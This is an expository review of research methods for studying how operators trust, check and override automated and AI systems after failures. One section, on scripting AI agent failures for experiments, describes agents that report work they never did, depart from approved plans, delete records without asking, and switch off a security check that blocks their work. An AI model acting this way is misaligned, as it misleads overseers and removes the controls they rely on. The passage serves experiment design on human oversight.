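Virtual reality makes dramatic failures easy to stage. *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) put 39 people in headsets in a virtual warehouse with a cobot, an industrial robot built to work alongside people. Participants pulled a lever to make the cobot fetch a package. It succeeded in two of six tasks, and in the other four it either failed to grip the package or knocked over a shelf. After half of these failures, a screen explained what had happened. Participants then climbed a staircase and fetched the package themselves.

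Trust averaged 4.04 on a six-point scale after the successful tasks and 2.71 after the failures.

| Average trust after a failure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper failed | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Shelf knocked over | 2.35 | 2.76 |

Glawe and colleagues describe the effects of severity and explanation as large, which is true by the statistical convention they use. But each changed trust by about 0.3 points on the scale, whereas the presence of any failure lowered it by 1.3. The researchers randomised the order of the six tasks, which balances out fatigue but mixes first failures with later ones. The cobot also failed in four of the six tasks, which gave people little chance to become complacent. Because the researchers told participants to try the cobot every time, the study shows how obvious failures affect trust but not whether people would have noticed a failure or stopped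 using the cobot.

An experiment with a physical robot suggests that the first of several failures reduces trust the most. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, with no significant trend after that. Whether the robot repeated the same failure or switched to a new one made no significant difference to trust, although only 18 people saw the same failure repeated.

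Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied what the robot said after a failure. When it had failed to pick up a piece or had put one in the wrong place, participants trusted it more if it admitted that something might be wrong than if it carried on regardless. After a 15-second freeze, the admission made no significant difference. Experimenters therefore have to design what a system reports about its failure as well as the failure itself. In both this study and the warehouse one, every specific explanation was true.

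In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students wore headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The robot's accuracy started at 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and each student pressed a button after forming an impression of it. The accuracy then moved without notice to another of these levels or stayed the same. When students felt sure of the new level, they said whether the robot had improved, got worse or not changed.

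Participants were right in 67 per cent of trials when accuracy changed by 50 percentage points and in 48 per cent when it changed by 25. When nothing had changed, they were right in only 36 per cent of trials, about what guessing among three answers would give, and reported a change in the rest. They knew that changes were likely, which may have encouraged them to see one.

Students usually decided after watching five to seven objects. Furuya and colleagues compare them unfavourably with a simple counting rule, but the comparison is too generous to the rule. When a robot improves from 50 to 75 per cent accuracy, the rule detects the improvement if at least four of six attempts succeed, which would happen 83 per cent of the time. Students were right in half of these trials. However, when a robot starts at 25 per cent, two successes in six count as an improvement, and an unchanged robot would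 produce at least that many 47 per cent of the time. The rule also depends on knowing the starting accuracy, which students had to estimate.

Real operators face a harder version of the task, because few organisations would deploy a system that is wrong half the time. Suppose that an AI's accuracy drops from 99 to 95 per cent. The chance that it makes no error at all in the next 20 decisions is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

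so more than a third of operators would have nothing to notice, even if every error were visible. An experimenter can exaggerate the decline, as Furuya and colleagues did, or run much longer sessions. Exaggeration makes the experiment practical, but the result may not apply to the small declines that matter in use.

### What counts as an automation failure

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how a machine would fail. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that researchers have never properly explained which failures are suitable for testing predictions about human performance. If the definition is too narrow, the predictions cover too little of what happens in practice, but if it is too broad, they are hard to test. They discuss three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition and offer a first classification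 of failures.

The Tempe crash does not fit a narrow definition of failure well either, because Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking.

One of the fifteen commentaries on the paper, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), emphasizes the information the interface gives the crew, because automation that performs as designed can still lead to a safety event. The same behaviour could therefore be harmless with one display and dangerous with another, so experimenters need to plan the display as carefully as the error.

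In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes the original classification as covering elementary failures, systemic failures, and breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. Cooke would widen it further, to whole systems of several people and machines. This would include Uber's removal of the second operator, which an experiment with one participant and one AI would not capture unless the researcher compared lone operators with pairs.

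Skraaning and Jamieson's classification sorts failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, which helps in designing training scenarios. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) complements it with four classes based on how people and automation interact, drawing on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that safety science needs a classification to make progress, but thinks one might be useful in testing and evaluation.

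The criticism of narrow definitions is convincing, but the broadest category, a breakdown in interaction, causes problems in an experiment because it depends partly on what the operator does. If researchers count an operator's confusion as the failure, they can no longer test whether the failure causes confusion. They can instead stage a display that hides what the AI is doing and count how many people become confused.

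Researchers disagree about the "lumberjack effect", the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find this pattern among professional operators in realistic simulations, and critics blamed the study's methods. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment suggests another possible reason for the disagreement. More automation did not significantly change how many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, but it did harm their manual control once the aid was gone. A researcher who staged only the wrong diagnosis would therefore have reached a different conclusion about the effect from one who staged only the loss of the aid.

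### Scripting the failures of AI agents

Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 accounts of agent failures, posted between January 2025 and June 2026, into 23 kinds that experimenters could choose from. Some would be fairly easy to reproduce.

| Failure | Share of accounts | A possible script | What would be hard to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | The agent repeats one step while its display looks busy | Tasks long enough for waiting to seem normal |
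| Departs from the agreed plan | 11.5% | The agent changes one step after the participant approves the plan | A participant who cares how the work gets done |
| Reports work it never did | 10.3% | The agent reports 15 updated files, but one is unchanged | Convincing answers to follow-up questions |
| Takes a serious step without asking | 4.2% | The agent deletes old records to free up space | A loss that feels real |
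| Gets round a security control | 1.3% | The agent switches off a check that blocks its work | Enough familiarity with the system to notice |

The shares are a poor guide to how often each failure occurs, because people choose what to post and failures that nobody noticed go unreported. An experimenter who staged failures in these proportions would repeat the bias of the maze pilots on a larger scale. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated bypassing a security control as the most severe failure, yet it makes up barely one in a hundred accounts.

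False reports of finished work are good failures to script. In one account, an agent had supposedly updated 15 files, but in one of them it had written a function and never used it. A researcher could copy this case closely. Participants would need access to the files as well as the agent's summary, since otherwise they could not check it. One surveyed user routinely reviewed the actual changes before accepting an agent's work, and an experiment should allow for participants who do the same.

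A scripted failure is harder to stage when a participant asks the agent whether it is sure. A fixed reply may not fit the question. A live model would answer naturally, but it might admit the error to one participant and defend it to another. Instructing the model to defend the error would make its answers more consistent, but it would also turn an honest mistake into a deliberate lie, which may be worded differently.

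A compromise is to let a real agent work until it makes a suitable mistake, then save its files and its full working history. Every participant would start from a copy of that saved state, and the live model would respond from then on. The original error would be authentic and identical for everyone. Later conversations would differ, so the researcher would have to record whether the agent admitted the error and analyse the cases where it did separately.

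Errors buried in long tasks are harder to stage, because shortening the task makes the error easier to find. If a task has N steps, one of them wrong, and an operator inspects k steps at random, the chance of inspecting the wrong one is

k / N

An operator who inspects 20 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of checking any given faulty step in a task of 200 steps, and a 50 per cent chance in a task of 40. Operators do not choose at random, but a version short enough for a half-hour laboratory session will still tend to make them look more effective than they are. The researcher could instead have participants take over a long task near its end, with its full record available. This would fairly test someone who reviews finished work, but not someone whose attention has drifted over several hours of watching. Long records are also tiring to read in a headset, so a desktop screen may suit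 this kind of failure better.

Scripts also go out of date. Over the 18 months of posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the accounts, while the share in which agents ran endlessly, wasted resources or stopped too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and users gave them larger tasks. An experiment built around the typical complaint of early 2025 could already be training participants to look for a failure that has become less common.

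## How trust, override and ignoring are measured

After an AI fails, the researcher has to work out how the operator responded and why. Many studies use trust questionnaires, which are cheap and suit almost any system. Trust ratings are related to behaviour, but too loosely to replace a record of what people did.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) compared trust in an AI with willingness to delegate to it among 56 participants, mostly computer science students. For each of seven questions about videos, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and rated their trust in it from 0 to 4. They then said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI, use it but check its work, or hand the task over completely. In 172 of the 217 trials (79 per cent)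 where participants rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still chose to check the AI's work or reject the AI.

When a participant's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. But participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, with no matching rise in trust. This finding is exploratory, and the trend might reflect learning or fatigue. If operators become complacent in the same way, trust ratings won't be enough to detect it. Participants only stated their intentions, and their choices had no effect on the next trial.

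In a doctoral dissertation, Steffen Hösterey (the Hoesterey of the ViRTRAS experiments) tested whether trust explains how a system's reliability affects behaviour. This calls for a mediation analysis, which estimates an indirect effect:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much trust changes when reliability changes, and b is how much behaviour changes with each extra point of trust when reliability stays the same. Suppose a more reliable aid raises trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each extra point goes with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in checking. Trust then accounts for a fall of 5 percentage points (a × b). If checking falls by 20 percentage points altogether, the other 15 have some other cause.

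Of the trust measures Hösterey tested, only a single-item rating mediated the link between reliability and behaviour, and only when participants were at risk. Hösterey concludes that trust ratings predict behaviour only if people have something to lose, and even then are a limited substitute for observing it. Chancey and colleagues similarly found that trust helped to explain compliance only when participants faced a longer session.

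An experimenter can randomise reliability but not trust, so the link between trust and checking (b) is still a correlation. A cautious person may give low trust ratings and check often without either causing the other. A link found with only one measure in one condition could also be due to chance, so it needs to be replicated.

People can report less trust in an aid and still check it less. Early in the 2022 ViRTRAS experiment, people given the full diagnosis reported less trust in their aid than people given the partial one, yet they checked fewer readings, partly because they could finish the job without opening any. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the partial-diagnosis group relied on the aid more.

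### Problems with the standard questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7.

The expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticises how three researchers built the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. They tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements, and parts of their statistical analysis were non-standard. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. A constant upward bias would barely affect a comparison between two groups, but it matters when a researcher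 claims that operators trust a system too much.

Researchers usually reverse the ratings for the negative statements, then average all 12 ratings into one score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch trustworthy or untrustworthy AI and rate it. The ratings fitted two separate factors better than a single scale running from distrust to trust. The DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed older data on the same basis.

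The average is hard to interpret because it combines two factors, confidence and wariness. An operator who gives every statement a 4 averages 4. Another who gives a 6 to all seven positive and all five negative statements averages 4.3 after the negative scores are reversed. The first operator has no strong view, while the second is both confident and wary and might watch the AI quite differently.

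The most favourable evidence comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports four studies with 902 people in total. Trust scores were higher for AI systems that performed well or acted with integrity. In the first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained over 70 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use the system. But participants had only read a short description of an AI, and they rated their trust and intentions one after the other. The paper recommends testing the trust scale against actual behaviour.

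The same paper offers a three-statement version, which would be much less disruptive in a headset. But all three statements are positive, so the short version does not measure distrust separately.

Switching to another trust scale may change what the researcher is measuring. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) found that Jian and colleagues' scale and the one Chancey and colleagues used measure different things. Rewording a scale is also risky, because altering even parts of it can undo its validation, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025).

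Scharowski and colleagues point out that single-item trust ratings usually lack quality control and make studies hard to compare. But *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* found that a single item detected changes in trust as well as two validated questionnaires did, and Hösterey's only successful measure was a single item. For an experiment with a deadline, asking one question shortly before the failure and again afterwards seems a sensible compromise. A rating taken only afterwards mixes the trust that guided the operator with their reaction to the failure.

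### Counting checks and overrides

The most direct measure of checking is the share of necessary checks an operator makes:

checking share = necessary readings opened / readings necessary to verify the AI

The denominator, the number of readings needed, depends on the situation. In ViRTRAS, confirming a harmful atmosphere takes two specific readings, but confirming a harmless one takes all four. Someone who always opens two can therefore score 100 per cent on one trial and 50 per cent on the next. Participants also get full credit for a reading they open but misread, as several of Manzey and colleagues' students did.

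The acceptance rate is the share of the AI's outputs or actions that the operator lets stand, and the override rate is the share that the operator replaces, reverses or stops. Both are hard to interpret unless the researcher separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect operator accepts 90 per cent of its outputs and a passive one accepts them all. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI. They object that such figures do not show whether people were right to agree.

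An override can be timed from when the AI goes wrong or from when the error first becomes visible, and in a slow failure these may be minutes apart. A safety manager cares about the time from the start of the failure because it measures how long the harm lasts, but timing from when the error becomes visible is fairer to the operator, who could not have seen it earlier.

Average override times can mislead when they leave out operators who never act. Suppose an experimenter compares two alarms, with ten operators each, in an episode where the AI's mistake becomes irreversible after ten seconds. With the first alarm, nine operators override the AI, after six seconds on average. With the second, only four do, after four seconds on average. The second alarm looks faster, although six of its ten users never stopped the AI.

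Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this mistake. It treats an operator who has not acted by the end as a censored observation: the researcher knows only that the time to override is longer than the time observed. The share of operators who have still not overridden the AI at time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d_i / n_i) over every override time t_i up to t

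where d_i is the number who override at t_i and n_i is the number who, just before then, were still under observation and had not acted. With ten operators and one override at three seconds, S falls to 0.9. If another operator's headset fails at four seconds, eight remain. One more override at five seconds gives 0.9 × 7/8, or about 0.79. The operator with the broken headset counts for as long as the researcher could observe them and then drops out of the calculation.

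This method assumes that people who drop out would have gone on to act at much the same rate as those who remain. That is reasonable when a headset breaks, but the method can't show how long someone who never noticed the failure would have taken to act. It is also misleading when harm ends the episode, because an operator whose virtual car has already hit a pedestrian has failed to override in time and shouldn't be treated as someone who might have succeeded later. Researchers can avoid both problems by also reporting the simple proportion of operators who stopped the AI before the harm occurred.

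### Keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones

An operator can fail by following an AI's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two proportions for measuring these failures separately. In their method, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer.

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

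relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which an operator keeps a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. An operator who does so in seven of ten cases scores 0.7. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which an operator with a wrong first answer switches to correct advice, so switching in two of eight cases gives 0.25. Both measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, agreement does not show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

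Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
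| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without explanations, people kept their first answer 71.9 per cent of the time when it was right and 70.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong, but the second suggests that they were almost equally stubborn in both cases. With explanations, the figures were 69.5 and 61.1 per cent, which is at least some sign of discernment. Researchers should therefore always report both shares together.

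Calculating either share requires the person's first answer, given before they see the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also defines reliance using the prediction a person makes before seeing the AI's. An operator with only four seconds to respond may not have time to record a first answer. Asking for one also changes what people do. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, a timer raised overreliance much more when the advice came first than when people had already answered. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that students who consult a chatbot before forming a view have no first answer to give, and the same is true of an operator watching an AI agent work through a long task.

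A control group can partly fill the gap. Suppose one group answers a two-choice question without the AI, under the same deadline, and is right with probability h. Another group sees the AI's advice from the start. Let A_wrong be their accuracy when the advice is wrong and A_right their accuracy when it is right. If people almost never abandon an answer that the AI supports, then

relative self-reliance ≈ A_wrong / h

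relative AI reliance ≈ (A_right − h) / (1 − h)

If people are right 70 per cent of the time alone, 45 per cent with wrong advice and 85 per cent with right advice, the estimates are 0.64 and 0.5. The assumption held in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task. Running the formulas backwards on the hotel reviews gives accuracies after advice of 54.3 and 54.6 per cent, within two percentage points of the real ones. However, the estimates describe groups, not individuals, and require equally difficult questions in every condition.

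### Discernment and willingness to override

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they reject advice. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. For an operator, the signal is an AI error and the report is an override.

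Let H be the override rate when the AI is wrong and F the override rate when it is right. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discernment. It is zero for someone who overrides equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The second, c, is the criterion, which is positive when the operator needs strong evidence before acting and negative when slight evidence is enough. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models act.

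Here is an invented example of the same operators working calmly and under a deadline.

| | Calm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate when the AI is wrong (H) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Override rate when the AI is right (F) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Discernment (d') | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.61 |

The deadline doubles the share of AI errors that get through, from 20 to 40 per cent. d' barely changes, so operators discern errors about as well as before but are less willing to override. Making an override easier to undo, for example by adding a pause button, would probably help more than training operators to recognise errors. Overall accuracy would show little of this, falling only from 80 to 76.5 per cent with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

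Less willing doesn't necessarily mean worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out how the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. In simplified form, it is

β = [P(AI right) / P(AI wrong)] × [cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error]

and β is related to the criterion by ln β = c × d'. Suppose the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, so the first ratio is 19. The calm operators' criterion of 0 is then ideal if a missed error costs 19 times as much as a needless override. The rushed operators' 0.61 is ideal if it costs about 6.6 times as much. An experimenter who wants to say that a deadline made people too reluctant therefore has to state the costs, and participants need to know them too.

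An operator may also reasonably use more than one criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that someone working with an alarm system should require less evidence of danger after an alarm than without one. A single c calculated from trials with and without alarms therefore doesn't describe the operator's criterion in either kind of trial.

Both measures depend heavily on which trials are used to calculate F. If the researcher counts every uneventful moment as a chance for a needless override, F might be 0.01. With H at 0.60, d' then rises to 2.58, but only because most of those moments looked normal. The researcher should instead calculate F from episodes in which a correct AI does something that looks suspicious.

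Estimating d' is also difficult when an operator sees few AI errors. If the operator overrides every error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, so two overrides out of two become 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. But each operator has only one first AI failure, and the correction turns a single override into 0.75 and a single miss into 0.25, neither of which gives a useful d' for an individual.

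The researcher can pool the group's first failures instead, but pooling people with different criteria understates their discernment. Suppose half of the operators have an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.50, and the other half have an H of 0.50 and an F of 0.05. Everyone's d' is 1.64, but the pooled rates, 0.725 and 0.275, give a d' of 1.20.

If each condition in the invented example rested on 50 separate episodes with a wrong AI and 50 with a right one, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in d' would be about ±0.85. The shift in c would be clear, but the data would not establish that discernment was equally good across conditions. Moussaïd and colleagues' claim that stress left imitation unchanged is weaker for the same reason.

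A rise in c can reflect inattention as well as greater reluctance to override. Suppose a deadline does not change anyone's criterion but makes a quarter of operators miss what is happening altogether, so they never override. H falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and F from 0.20 to 0.15. The formulas then give a d' of 1.29 and a c of 0.39, as if the whole group had become somewhat less discerning and more reluctant. The invented deadline group's F of 0.07 is too low for inattention alone to explain, but inattention could still account for part of the change, and the override rates are not enough to determine how much.

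### Telling failure to notice from a decision to rely

An operator who does nothing may have missed the failure, noticed it but not managed to act, or decided to leave the matter to the AI. Each case calls for a different remedy. Researchers can often distinguish them by combining three kinds of record.

| | Gaze | Action log | Answers straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | Never settles on the faulty gauge, or passes over it | No checks after the failure | Describes the gauge as normal |
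| Noticed but did not act | Returns to the gauge, perhaps moves to the stop button | Checks begun, or an override started and abandoned | Describes the fault and says why no action followed |
| Chose to rely | Looks at the gauge, then goes back to other work | Checks finished, then acceptance | Describes the reading and gives a reason for leaving it to the AI |

A headset with an eye tracker can record gaze without participants noticing a test. Holbrook and colleagues use one in their simulated shooting to record whether people see the exits and how long they look at the robot. They also track head movement as a sign of how widely people search for information, and pupil size and grip strength as signs of arousal. They hope to learn whether fear narrows attention so much that people overlook exit signs. Their analysis is exploratory so far. With this many measures, some will appear to predict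 trust by chance, so they plan to preregister any promising result and try to repeat it.

Gaze shows where a person's eyes pointed, but people can look at something without taking it in. They can also notice a flashing light at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. Pupil size is hard to interpret in a virtual emergency because pupils respond to brightness as well as to fear, and a fire that lights up the room would change both.

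Action logs are better at showing the order of events. Chiatti and colleagues propose using them to reconstruct how much of a task a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control after a problem. They argue for interpreting these measures together, since someone who delegates a lot but steps in quickly may be overseeing the AI better than someone who delegates little and never checks its work. The proposal would suit experiments on AI agents, where a single label such as "checked" could mean either a glance at a summary or an hour of rework, but nobody has yet validated it. Logs also miss anything an operator does without entering input, such as reading a file already open on the screen.

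Researchers have to ask operators about their decisions, because only the operators can explain them. Stopping the simulation right after the response, as Manzey and colleagues did, leaves little time for memories to fade. It is better to ask "What did the pressure gauge show?" before "Did anything seem wrong?", because the second question suggests that something was wrong. Some operators who saw nothing will still say they had doubts, and others will present a lapse as a deliberate choice, particularly if they expect blame. Researchers can check both kinds of claim against the gaze record. An operator who claims to have judged the gauge reading harmless, but never looked towards the gauge, probably did not.

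Stopping the simulation cuts off anything the operator might have done a few seconds later and leads them to expect more failures. An experimenter could stop it for a random half of the participants and let it run for the others, using the first group to learn what people noticed and the second to time their overrides.

Operators who decided long before the failure that the AI did not need watching are the hardest to classify. Their gaze and log data look exactly like those of a distracted operator, and their explanations may be rationalisations. Changing the incentives is a better test than asking them more questions. If a group offered a large bonus for catching errors looks at the gauge much more often than a group without one, at least some of the inattention was a choice. If the bonus makes no difference, the display, the workload or the limits of human vigilance are likelier causes.

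## Whether students and online volunteers can stand in for trained operators

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or people recruited online. Professional operators differ from them in several ways, not all of which make professionals better at catching an AI's mistakes.

| What professionals have | How an experiment without it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Practised procedures | Volunteers spend time looking for the next step that they could have spent checking the AI |
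| Knowledge of how the plant or vehicle behaves | A wrong diagnosis looks as plausible as a right one |
| Experience with the particular system | Volunteers have not become complacent, but they also do not know the system's weak spots |
| A team | Nobody else can catch the error, and nobody else can be left to deal with it |
| Accountability for mistakes | Volunteers have less reason to check, and less reason to hesitate before overriding |

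Researchers use volunteers mainly because professionals are hard to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used college students at the University of Central Florida in its research on control-room design because it could not get enough trained operators for adequate statistical power.

Professionals also bring habits that can distort an experiment. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to have simulators for licensing tests and refresher training. Licensed operators may therefore treat any simulator session as a test and expect something to fail.

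### Operators and students on the same simplified reactor

Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho built Rancor, a simplified simulator of a nuclear power plant. It shows the plant as a diagram on a screen, and one person runs it with a mouse. Lew, Ulrich and colleagues (2017) write in *Applications of the rancor microworld nuclear power plant simulator* that non-experts can learn to operate it competently within an hour.

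*Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 professionals from Korean nuclear plants with 20 students on Rancor. The students were final-year undergraduates or graduate students in nuclear engineering, so they knew far more about reactors than an ordinary volunteer. The students trained for about three hours and the professionals for about two. Everyone then followed paper procedures through three normal scenarios, such as starting the reactor, and three with a fault, such as a failed pump.

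| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 6 | 9 |
| Workload rating | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| Seconds per task, normal scenarios | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Seconds per task, fault scenarios | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The students made 50% more errors than the professionals, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

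The last row of times was calculated from the published averages. Averaged over all scenarios, the two groups did not differ significantly in time per task, but professionals were slower than students in normal operation and faster when something had gone wrong. Professionals' time per task was 45 per cent shorter in the fault scenarios than in the normal ones, while students' was only 15 per cent shorter. The scenarios involved different tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of urgency. Still, a study of students alone would have shown that time per task was shorter in the fault scenarios, but would have greatly underestimated the difference for professionals.

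This matters because Park and colleagues hope eventually to work out how professionals would perform in a full-scope simulator from cheaper data on students. The simplest correction would be

estimated professional time = student time × (professional time / student time in an earlier comparison)

In the normal scenarios, the ratio of professionals to students is 6.18 / 5.57, or 1.11. Multiplying the students' 4.7 seconds in the fault scenarios by this ratio gives an estimate of 5.2 seconds for the professionals, which is further from their actual 3.4 seconds than the students' uncorrected time. Any model that corrects student results this way would need a separate comparison of the two groups in emergencies, the hardest conditions in which to test professionals.

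Higher workload ratings also went with more errors among students (a correlation of 0.49), but among professionals the correlation was only 0.17 and could be due to chance. A designer who had tested only students might use high ratings as a warning of errors, and this might not work in a real control room. The analysis treats the 120 runs in each group as independent, although each person contributed six, so the difference between the groups is less certain than it looks.

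In normal operation, professionals looked mainly at the core temperature, while students also kept looking back at the control rods and power controls. Experimenters who use gaze to judge whether someone noticed a fault should therefore expect professionals to need fewer glances.

Rancor tests only some of the professionals' advantages. The professionals worked alone, on an interface that was new to them, and could not damage a real plant. Equipment failed in the scenarios, but no AI gave bad advice, so the study does not show whether professionals would have been quicker to reject it.

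### An experiment with experienced drone operators

Recruiting professionals does not guarantee a clear result. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of about six years' experience. The operators spent an hour in the Army's own simulator, searching a busy area for a wanted person. They also had to check alerts from a new system for spotting armoured vehicles. The alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent for the rest.

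The groups did not differ significantly on two trust questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected a difference of one standard deviation, but the difference they found was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

One explanation is that experienced operators care less about how accurate an aid is, perhaps because they always verify its alerts. But no novices took part, so the study cannot show that experience made the difference. The sample was also too small, because the pandemic interrupted recruitment before the team reached its planned 34 people. With 11 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.85 standard deviations, so the true effect could be nearly as large as expected.

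The operators were also tired, because they came to the laboratory in the evening after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and none would give up a day off. Wilson and colleagues report that accuracy affected trust most among the most fatigued operators, but this analysis divides 22 people into six groups averaging fewer than four people each. Operators who are available for research may not be in the state in which they usually work, a problem that rested students do not have.

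The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. Given how many questions the operators answered, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. The researchers also recorded how operators used the alerts, but published only the questionnaire results. The records of checks and overrides might have shown a difference that the trust scales missed.

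### Does more automation make failures worse for professionals?

The longest argument about whether laboratory findings apply to professionals is over the degree of automation, or how much of a job the machine does. A low-degree aid might only collect information, while a high-degree one diagnoses the fault, chooses a response and carries it out.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 studies that had compared different degrees of automation. They were looking for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse after a failure. More automation was associated with both, and also with lower workload and poorer situation awareness. Only nine of the studies had measured how well people performed when they had to take over the task by hand. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students.

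The studies rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study. Across studies, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown. These correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell with more automation, not by how much, so a designer could not use them to predict how many seconds slower an operator would be in an emergency with a more automated system.

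Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results held in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned why design guidance still relied on a model of doubtful predictive value. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their search for the trade-off in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight licensed crews of three worked through plant procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation did not significantly change workload or how well crews handled the failure, and situation awareness rose instead of falling.

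Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, first object that the valve failed, not the computer support. A working support system might well help a crew manage a broken valve. The objection is only partly right, because the stuck valve kept the automated procedure from moving to its next step, so crews did lose some of its help. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how operators respond when automation stops. It provides very little about how they respond to an AI that is confidently wrong, because the system never gave crews wrong advice.

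The measure of awareness is a weaker point in the study. After each scenario, crews rated how important various plant readings had been. Asking afterwards was reasonable, because stopping a realistic simulation to question the crew would disrupt their work. But as Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A supervisor who has to catch an AI's error needs to know the valve's current state.

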